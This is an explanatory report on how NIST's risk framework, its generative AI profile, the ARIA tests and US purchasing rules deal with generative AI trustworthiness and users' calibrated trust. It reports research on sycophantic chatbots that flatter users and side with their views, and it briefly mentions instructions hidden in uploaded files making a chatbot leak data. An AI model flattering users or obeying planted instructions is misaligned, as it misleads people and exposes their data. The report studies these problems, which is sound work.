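# How Regulations and Standards Treat the Trustworthiness of Generative AI

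## Trust, trustworthiness and the rules that deal with them

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code in response to requests. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which run on large language models. These are statistical models that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write new text a piece at a time. People now ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles, work and marriages. Governments and standards bodies have responded with rules, many of which call for "trustworthy" AI.

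Most regulations and standards use "trustworthy" to describe the technology or the company that makes it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. An expert group convened by the European Commission set out seven requirements in 2019, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the approach of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, back to them. Neither list settles whether the people who use a system trust it to the right degree. Half the customers may ignore a reliable chatbot from a careful company, or customers may believe everything a bad chatbot from a careless company tells them.

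### Two ideas that share a word

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system, or in the organisation behind it, that justify relying on it. User trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, whether or not that reliance is justified. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a matter of system properties such as competence and reliability.

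Researchers disagree about which qualities make AI trustworthy. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found a tension between work that grounds trustworthiness in transparency and work that grounds it in demonstrated reliability, even if the system is opaque. Lawyers tend to define trustworthiness differently. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), written while the AI Act was still a draft, reads the Act as treating trustworthiness as a matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which would allow a system to satisfy the law even if nobody trusted it.

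Calibrated trust is user trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where engineers wanted operators to know when to rely on a machine. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits the term to the researchers John Lee and Katrina See. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that matches a system's reliability by luck does not meet this condition. For example, someone who believes a chatbot because it is polite may happen to have picked a reliable one, but their trust would not fall if the chatbot got worse. Safety alone does not produce calibrated trust either. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* argues that people will either blindly accept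 or completely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that reliance does not always reflect trust, since people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right. A common source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated output. Underreliance gets less attention, although according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026) it can do as much harm.

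### Counting misplaced trust

Both failures can be expressed as fractions. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the user goes along with. Underreliance is the matching share of right answers that the user turns down:

- overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

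Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts all 100 answers. Ben accepts 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The developer then improves the system until it gets 95 right, and Ann still accepts them all.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, system 80% right | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 0% |
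| Ben, system 80% right | 4 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20% | 10% |
| Ann, system 95% right | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 100% | 0% |

Ann is better off with the improved system because she now believes 5 wrong answers instead of 20. But she is no better calibrated, since she still believes every wrong answer she gets and would continue to if the system got worse again. A rule can therefore improve a system without making its users better calibrated.

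Calibration does not always matter more, however. If Ben keeps the same rates with the improved system, he accepts 1 error and rejects nine or ten right answers, so he misjudges about twice as many answers as Ann does. With Ben's rates, blind acceptance produces fewer misjudgements once the system is right more than about 89% of the time. At 95%, Ben's caution is still worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which is plainly the case for a drug dose but probably not for a restaurant tip.

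The fractions count every match between user and machine, so Ann's score would look the same if she had worked out all the answers herself and happened to agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten used this simpler count, and ten used a stricter one in which participants answer alone before they see the AI's advice. The stricter count measures how often users switch when they start out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. The remaining two experiments measured the AI's good or bad influence on the final decision. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Trust questionnaires cannot replace these measures, because a high trust score does not show whether a person accepts the right answers.

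### Why generative systems strain the older ideas

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) contrasts chatbots, which people often trust sooner and after less checking, with factory control systems, whose operators have training, a manual and a machine with a known job. An error rate can also show how reliable a machine is when it has only one job. A generative system attempts almost anything its user asks, so good results in summarising contracts are weak evidence that its advice on a rash will be good.

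Many of those tasks have no correct answer to check a reply against. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a user may follow the general direction of a reply while doubting a particular fact in it, and that nobody can judge relationship advice right or wrong on the spot. They propose defining overreliance by its outcome, as relying on the system and failing to get the result one wanted, which might have to be checked days or weeks later. That is sensible, but it makes overreliance much harder to measure than it is with the fractions above.

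NIST uses the term "confabulation" for false content that a generative system states with confidence, which most people call hallucination. A confabulated court case reads just like a real one. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) trace the difficulty of telling them apart to training, which does not preserve access to sources and so leaves users to verify the output. They recommend "hopeful skepticism" in place of trust. Better models may not solve this, since Ibrahim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to become more convincing and harder to spot. In the worked example, the five errors left at 95% may be the ones Ben would miss.

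The conversational manner of generative AI also affects how people trust it. Experiments on reliance usually ask the user to accept or reject a recommendation at a specific point. A conversation has no such point, and a suggestion in the second reply can shape how the user frames the question in the tenth. Human-like talk also encourages people to credit the program with knowledge or concern.

Thousands of products can use the same model. EU law calls such a model a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many systems. The provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank, uses a system under its own authority. The end user, who reads the output, is often neither the provider nor the deployer. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana et al., 2025)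 cites earlier work showing that trust extends along this whole supply chain. A customer who trusts a bank's chatbot may really be trusting the bank, which in turn trusts a model provider the customer has never heard of.

### Why people trust generative AI

Researchers have not agreed on a model of trust in generative AI, according to *Generative Confidants* (2026), and a human-like manner seems to have mixed effects. The clearest experimental result is that people trust a chatbot more when it seems competent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, most of them young adults, hold more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots instructed to adopt different manners. Among the 58 whose chatbots varied in warmth and competence, going from the least to the most competent manner raised trust by about 2.3 points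 on a seven-point scale, while going from the least to the most warm raised it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

People respond to competence as they perceive it. Gulati and Oliver argue that four things drive trust in chatbots: fluent language, human-like social cues, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. A system can have all four and still be wrong. They also suggest that meeting the EU's seven requirements could lower user trust, because honest disclosure of error rates and data practices would weaken the impression of mastery. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test this claim. If it holds, the fall in trust need not be a failure. A user who read the error rate and started checking answers would trust the system less, but that trust would better match the system's actual reliability.

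A model can also gain trust by agreeing with its users. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to flatter users and side with them, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants had more trust in both the ability and the morals of a sycophantic model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four personas and challenged its answers to factual questions. The "objective" persona, instructed to put accuracy before agreement, scored 81.9% under this pressure, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the personas or took its advice on their emails. They rated the objective persona less trustworthy than the uninstructed model, and less respectful and satisfying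 than all the others.

The sycophantic personas did not earn significantly higher ratings than the uninstructed model, possibly because that model was already sycophantic. On one set of questions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. The tasks also involved few checkable facts, so participants had little chance to catch a sycophantic model in an error, and the result does not show that people would prefer such a model for a tax question. User ratings were still shown to be a poor substitute for measuring reliability, and a company that tunes its product to please customers will not find the gap between ratings and reliability by asking them.

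Pessianzadeh and colleagues classified 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit communities, written between late 2022 and mid-2025. Trust in generative AI modestly outweighed distrust, and personal experience was the most frequent reason people gave for either. People who post in these communities are not typical users. Personal experience is also a reasonable basis for trust only when users notice errors, and they often don't notice confabulations.

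The most direct evidence on reliance comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, who gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one with equal confidence. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. By the fractions above, that is underreliance of 7.3% and overreliance of 79.8%. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those who worked alone, 77% against 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were faulty. Participants who reported more trust in AI followed its wrong answers more often.

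One can defend the participants, because ordinary chatbots do not fail on half of all puzzles and nobody told them that this one did. Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments partly answers this defence. They paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. Overreliance fell from 80% to about 58%, and underreliance fell from about 12% to 8%. The chatbot was no better than before, so the participants' calibration improved without any change in the chatbot, the reverse of what happened to Ann. But the improvement was far from complete, and it required immediate feedback that chatbots in daily use cannot give.

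### Kinds of rule, and who checks them

A voluntary framework is published advice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American example. Organisations that adopt it check their own work, and NIST does not certify them. The EU expert group's requirements come with an optional self-assessment list for companies. Such advice gains force when a statute or contract refers to it.

ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard from two international standards bodies, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. An independent certification body audits the organisation, and an accreditation body can vouch for the auditor. Because the standard covers management systems, the audit concerns processes, and a certificate does not show how often a chatbot is right.

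Public authorities enforce binding law, and their powers may include demanding documents, imposing fines or taking a product off the market, though the company often makes the first compliance check itself. Some laws also let injured people sue. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers.

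A code of practice is a voluntary document that a company signs and follows to show that it meets a legal duty. The company has that duty whether or not it signs. The regulator can judge a signatory against the code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

Purchasing rules work through contracts. A government states what kind of AI its agencies may buy, the buying agency checks the vendor, and a vendor that does not meet the requirements can lose the contract. The general public benefits only if the vendor sells everyone the same product.

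Assessors need specific criteria to check against. *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) finds little overlap between the norms and the technical work on reliable systems, and describes the existing assessment tools as high-level. Assessors can more easily confirm that a company has a policy on accuracy than that its chatbot is accurate.

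### Four questions for every rule

Each of these instruments can do something for trustworthiness, for calibrated trust, for both or for neither. Four questions separate the possibilities.

1. What must the system or its maker be like? The answer may concern the output, such as its accuracy, or only the organisation's paperwork and procedures.

2. What must the company tell the end user? A notice that the user is talking to a machine differs from a warning that the machine is often wrong about medicines. Information may also fail to change behaviour. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, showing users the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, while designs that forced people to think before accepting an answer helped.

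3. Does anyone measure how users respond? A company can test its model thoroughly and never learn whether its customers behave like Ann or like Ben. Measuring that takes studies with real people and some known errors, or at least records of how often users check what they read.

4. What can a user do when trust turns out to be misplaced? The possibilities run from a button for reporting a bad answer, through a complaint to a regulator, to a claim for damages. A right that belongs to the deployer may be no use to the end user who acted on the answer.

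## The NIST risk framework and its generative AI profile

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 law. The framework covers all kinds of AI, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size that design, build, deploy or use AI systems. One of the framework's two parts explains what makes an AI system trustworthy, and the other sets out what an organisation can do about the risks.

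### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The examples in the last column, which are not NIST's, apply each characteristic to a chatbot on a bank's website.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What it asks of a bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it | It quotes the right fee, however the customer words the question |
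| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | It does not encourage a customer in distress to harm himself |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected changes | Instructions hidden in an uploaded file do not make it leak data |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system that suits their role | Customers can learn that a machine wrote the reply and who answers for it |
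| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | A customer can find out why it recommended one account over another |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data | It does not reveal one customer's details to another |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and unequal performance | It works as well in Spanish as in English |

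NIST takes several of its definitions from international standards. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, because a system that fails at its job is not trustworthy even if it has other merits. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics, since outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

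The characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and an organisation may have to choose between a more accurate model and one it can interpret. NIST gives no formula for these choices and leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two banks can both follow the framework even if one tolerates one wrong answer in twenty and the other only one in a thousand.

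NIST expects that managing risks will make systems more trustworthy "and in turn, cultivate public trust", and that transparency will increase people's confidence by helping them understand a system. But Ann, the user in the earlier example who accepts every answer, trusted the chatbot just as much before it improved. Gulati and Oliver also argue that reporting error rates honestly could lower trust. In discussing explainability, NIST assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output, but chatbot users often have the opposite problem, in that they understand the output and believe it.

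In slides from April 2026, NIST (2026) still described the "North Star" of its AI programme as strengthening trust in AI, speeding up its adoption and expanding American dominance. Stronger trust would help people who reject good answers from AI but harm those who already accept bad ones.

The practical part of the framework has four functions, each with its own categories and subcategories:

- Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility.
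- Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- Measure tests the system for the risks that the organisation has mapped.
- Manage covers the response, which may include switching the system off.

The Govern function applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three functions can be applied separately to each system. A few subcategories concern end users, such as one under Measure that calls for a process through which users can report problems and appeal outcomes. But the framework is voluntary, so an organisation doesn't have to provide such a process, and the framework gives users no right to demand one.

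### Twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1). It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and links each one to characteristics from the framework. The table gives these characteristics in shortened form.

| Risk | What it covers | Linked characteristics |
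|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Safe, explainable |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | Valid, safe, explainable, fair |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | Safe, secure |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | Safe, secure, accountable, private |
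| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used in training and operation | Safe, accountable |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance, overly uniform output | Valid, fair |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance, aversion, treating the system as human, emotional entanglement | All except secure |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Valid, safe, accountable, explainable |
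| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself | Valid, safe, secure, private |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Accountable, private, fair |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent | Safe, private, fair |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted data, models and software from other companies | All seven |

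Some of the links are puzzling. NIST does not connect confabulation with accountability and transparency, although telling people how often a chatbot makes things up seems to be a matter of transparency.

Most of the profile consists of 212 suggested actions. Each has a code and one or more tags naming the risks it addresses. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under subcategory 2.5 of Measure. NIST notes that an action meant for a developer may be irrelevant to a deployer, so each organisation has to choose the actions that apply to it.

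### Confabulation, from risk to action

Suppose the bank builds its chatbot on another company's model to answer questions about accounts, fees and loans. Confabulation is an obvious worry. NIST's definition includes replies that contradict the prompt or the chatbot's earlier statements, and NIST warns about invented reasoning or citations that make a wrong answer look justified. It calls confabulation a natural result of how generative models work, since they imitate the statistical patterns of their training data. The bank should therefore expect some false answers even from a good model.

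The framework's text on validity, the most useful of the linked material, says that accuracy figures should come from realistic test sets that represent the expected use, and that the organisation should document its method. For the bank, this means testing the chatbot with questions customers ask, including misspellings, and checking the replies against its own terms and conditions. NIST also suggests breaking the results down, which matters here because a chatbot that is right 97% of the time could still get most mortgage questions wrong.

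Eighteen actions carry the confabulation tag, ten of them under Measure. The bank would first set the minimum performance required to approve the launch (GV-1.3-002). It would look at benchmark scores when choosing a model (MS-2.3-001) but not generalise from a few impressive demonstrations (MS-2.5-001). Staff would check the sources the chatbot cites before and after the launch (MS-2.5-003) and see how the chatbot performs in real-world conditions (MS-4.2-002). Once customers were using it, the bank would monitor it for confabulation (MG-4.1-002), record errors and near-misses (MG-4.3-002), and retrain or retire a model that fell outside the limits (MG-3.2-009).

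A bank that searched the profile by tag would miss some of the best advice. No action under Map has the confabulation tag, but comparing the system's output with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001) and fact-checking the output (MP-2.3-003) both plainly concern confabulation. NIST tagged both only with information integrity.

According to NIST, confabulation can do harm when users believe false content and act on it. But nearly all of the 18 actions deal with the system's output. The clearest exception is GV-5.1-002, which covers giving users, presumably including the bank's customers, documentation before they use the system. A line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes might be enough. None of the 18 actions involves finding out how many customers believed a wrong fee.

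### Human-AI Configuration

Customers' beliefs fall under the risk that NIST calls Human-AI Configuration. This covers ways of combining people and AI systems that lead people to treat the system as human, avoid it without good reason, defer to it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST recognises that people can trust generative AI too little or too much. It says that experts may be needlessly averse to it and so deprive themselves and others of its benefits, while people may over-rely on it as it becomes more reliable. It adds that automation bias can worsen other risks, including confabulation, and it discusses emotional entanglement in a single sentence.

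NIST attached this tag to 58 of the 212 actions, more than a quarter. The table below sorts these 58 by what they would do. Actions that "inform users" send information to people outside the organisation, including users. Actions that "measure users" collect evidence about what users understand, think or do, including ordinary feedback. The rest change the organisation itself, including its staffing, contracts, records and tests of the system. A few actions could go in more than one column, so the totals are approximate.

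| Function | Change the organisation | Inform users | Measure users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Map | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Measure | 17 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| Manage | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 39 | 7 | 12 | 58 |

Two thirds of the actions concern the organisation, such as reviewing vendor contracts, training incident responders and documenting instructions for data labellers. Many of these are sensible, but a company could complete all 39 without learning whether its customers believe the chatbot's mistakes. Two Govern actions (GV-3.2-004 and GV-5.1-001) provide for recourse when something goes wrong, and both let the company decide what the recourse will be.

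The most direct of the seven actions that inform users is MP-5.1-003, which is to "consider" disclosing that the company uses generative AI, depending on the audience and the risk. Another, GV-2.1-001, is to tell affected people about incidents and performance, but the suggested channels include public incident databases, which few bank customers read. None of the seven involves putting a warning next to a doubtful answer, where users would be most likely to notice it.

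Five of the 12 actions that measure users concern provenance, meaning where content came from and how people have changed it. For example, a company might test whether users understand a label or watermark. Other actions involve collecting complaints or gauging users' mood. MS-3.3-002 comes closest to measuring reliance. It calls for studies of how end users perceive AI content and may act on it. A company could use such a study to calculate overreliance and underreliance, but NIST does not ask for either figure.

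The word "over-reliance" appears in two of the 212 actions, once about quantitative metrics (MP-1.1-003) and once about third-party data (GV-6.2-001). Under another action, MS-4.2-004, companies would record when human operators override the AI's decisions. Those records would be a good start on measuring reliance, because each override is a rejected answer that someone could check for correctness. However, NIST did not tag this action with Human-AI Configuration, and the only analysis NIST suggests is whether the overrides were related to provenance.

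The profile emphasises provenance because NIST drew on a public working group that covered only governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST acknowledges that the profile's actions mainly address these four topics and says that future revisions will add others. The small number of actions on reliance may therefore reflect the group's remit more than a judgement that reliance is unimportant. An appendix describes field testing, a suitable method for studying reliance, which can include randomised experiments on how people use and make sense of AI-generated information.

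One action in the profile addresses anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as human. Companies should track human images and mentions of human feelings in their interfaces (MS-2.5-004). This is easy to do but may not reduce overreliance much. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, trust depended much more on competence than on warmth, so a bank could remove smiling avatars and still have customers who relied too much on its chatbot.

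### What experiments show about reliance

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer being right with the probability that people assigned to it after reading the model's explanation. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence evidently contained useful information about its likely errors that its usual explanations did not convey.

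A year earlier, Kim, Liao and colleagues had tested a simpler version in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal wording, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This makes it harder to follow all of NIST's advice, since the more effective first-person wording also makes the system sound more like a person.

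Explanations can make overreliance worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the replies included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

NIST treats describing why a system made a particular recommendation as a way to reduce risk. That is reasonable if the description is accurate, but a chatbot produces its explanation the same way it produces its answer, and NIST's generative AI profile warns that the explanation may be confabulated too. The bank could attach a paragraph of reasons to every reply, count this as progress on explainability and end up with more customers who believe wrong answers. Adding sources looks more useful, provided someone checks that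 they are real and support the answer.

It is less clear how much a company can achieve by having its AI express uncertainty. The two experiments on wording found a benefit, but the review by Raees and Papangelis found that showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference to appropriate reliance. This may be because people respond differently to a number than to a hesitant sentence. No design has come close to eliminating overreliance, and even the payments and instant feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment only reduced it.

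### NIST's withdrawn model of user trust

Before it published the framework, NIST had a draft theory of user trust. Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report numbered NISTIR 8332, argued that a trustworthy system does not automatically win people's trust, because trust depends on what the user perceives. They expressed the idea as a set of equations:

- user trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness
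- perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness
- perceived technical trustworthiness = the sum, over nine characteristics, of pertinence × sufficiency

User trust potential covers the user's own attributes, such as personality, age and experience with AI. User experience mainly means how easy and pleasant the system is to use. The nine characteristics resemble the later seven and include accuracy, safety and privacy. Pertinence is the share of the total weight that the user gives to a characteristic. Sufficiency is the system's measured score on that characteristic divided by the risk of the situation, rated from 1 to 10.

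In Stanton and Jensen's two examples, a doctor uses a diagnostic system in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10, and a student uses a music recommender, where the risk is 2. Both systems are 90% accurate. The doctor and the student each give accuracy 9 points, but the doctor's points for all nine characteristics total 65 and the student's total 44.

| | Pertinence of accuracy | Sufficiency of accuracy | Contribution to perceived trustworthiness |
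|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 9 ÷ 65 = 0.138 | 0.90 ÷ 10 = 0.09 | 0.012 |
| Student | 9 ÷ 44 = 0.205 | 0.90 ÷ 2 = 0.45 | 0.092 |

(The draft gives a slightly lower pertinence for the doctor because of an arithmetic error.) The same accuracy contributes more than seven times as much to the student's trust as to the doctor's. With the draft's scores, the nine characteristics add up to a perceived technical trustworthiness of about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music recommender. The recommender's total is much higher because so little is at stake, even though it scores 5% on safety and zero on privacy, accountability and objectivity.

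Unlike a list of characteristics, the model shows that two people can reasonably trust equally accurate systems to different degrees, but its details are harder to defend. Because sufficiency is a score divided by risk, even a flawless diagnostic system could not get above 0.1 in critical care, which does not fit how heavily doctors rely on the equipment there. More seriously, the formula uses the system's measured accuracy, although Stanton and Jensen argue mainly that perception matters. It therefore cannot represent the person most at risk of overreliance, such as someone who thinks a chatbot is 99% accurate when the true figure is 80%. Stanton and Jensen called the equations illustrative and left the choice of measurements to future research.

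NIST invited comments on the draft until July 30, 2021, and said that a final version would follow. Instead, it withdrew the report on January 4, 2023, without giving a reason or naming a replacement in the notice. Three weeks later, NIST released the Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI but does not include a model of the user.

Work on user trust continued on a smaller scale. NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page describes a study, published in 2025, that tested whether existing questionnaires about trust in automation also work for AI. Federal employees and members of the public imagined using AI systems in various settings and reported how much they would trust them. Their answers mostly fitted existing theory. Because participants only imagined the systems, the study could not show whether they would catch errors, but NIST used the findings to write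 questions for a programme in which people tried real applications.

### ARIA: testing systems with people

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing for its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use the application as they normally would, so this level is the most relevant to trust. NIST thought field testing might involve several thousand people, some of them in control groups.

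The pilot was more modest. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested on three tasks. Users asked about a television series without wanting spoilers, planned a meal around their dietary needs, or planned a trip. Each task stood in for something more serious. For example, spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and made-up travel advice represented confident falsehoods in general. The red teamers' instructions gave driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu as an example of the output they should try to elicit.

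NIST (2025) published the full report in November, covering 508 dialogues that seven annotators assessed. In a questionnaire after each task, field testers rated the information for accuracy, completeness and other qualities, and said how far they agreed with the statements "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application". They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, which is a closer measure of reliance than agreement with a statement about trust.

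NIST turned the assessments into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published one example for each task. These are the field-testing scores for validity and reliability:

| Task | Expert annotators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meals | 3.56 | 2.03 |

In two of the three examples, users saw less risk than the experts did. Overreliance would produce this pattern, but three examples are very little evidence, and the annotators and users were answering different questions. The users' scores also leave out the two statements about trust and reliance. Those scores combine ratings of how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was with whether the user noticed the application breaking a rule.

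ARIA's design could support a much better measure. A field test produces both a user's conversation, which an annotator can check for errors, and that user's opinion of the application. Comparing the two would show whether people who received false directions trusted the chatbot less than people who received correct ones. If they trusted it just as much, their trust was not calibrated.

NIST now lists ARIA as completed work. On September 18, 2026, it published a manual for planning the same kind of evaluation. It also took comments until October 6 on the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests of AI systems. The bank could use either the manual or the framework to study its customers, but nobody will require it to.

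### The revision and the new name

The White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed version 1.0 as under revision, and the 2023 text remains in use.

The fairness characteristic is an obvious candidate for rewriting because NIST explains it partly in terms of equity. NIST's summary of the plan mentions the framework but not the generative AI profile. If NIST edited the profile in the same way, the information integrity risk would need the most changes, because it is largely about misinformation. The confabulation and human-AI configuration risks could stay almost unchanged. Chatbots that federal agencies buy are also subject to separate purchasing rules on truthfulness.

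*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a NIST profile for critical infrastructure that will use the trustworthiness characteristics as the framework defines them. Its examples include robots with fail-safe controls and AI systems that alert human supervisors when conditions worsen. In July 2026 NIST also released draft templates for the documents that organisations publish about their AI systems. The templates might eventually give users who read such documents better information than the current profile does.

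Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term covers the existing legal definition of AI, so the order does not change which technologies federal law applies to. Existing regulations, contracts and other documents keep their wording. The president's science adviser is to propose a new legal definition, which Congress would have to enact.

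NIST had renamed its main AI page *Super intelligence* by the next day. Its page on human-centred research uses "SI" for current projects and "AI" for those it finished before the order. The AI Risk Management Framework has kept its name so far, but NIST is reviewing the framework's host website for compliance.

The new term "Super Intelligence" fits poorly with NIST's earlier care about language. A footnote in the generative AI profile records an objection that the word "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. "Super Intelligence" suggests superhuman characteristics, and under the order it applies to a bank's chatbot as much as to the most capable research model. Researchers could test whether the name affects trust by showing people the same answers under the old and new terms and counting how many wrong answers they accept.

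## US federal purchasing rules on truthful and neutral language models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025, the same day the White House directed NIST to revise its framework. Under the order, federal agencies may buy a large language model only if it was developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else, and it gives the public no right to sue over a biased model.

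On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued detailed instructions in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo, by OMB director Vought (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It is still in force and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and told them that compliance was mandatory.

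### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This principle concerns only what the model writes, whereas NIST's seven characteristics also cover properties such as privacy and resistance to attack.

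The duty to acknowledge uncertainty is the part of the policy most likely to improve users' calibration. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at judging a model's answers when its wording matched its internal confidence. But neither the order nor the memo requires particular wording or a check that users notice it.

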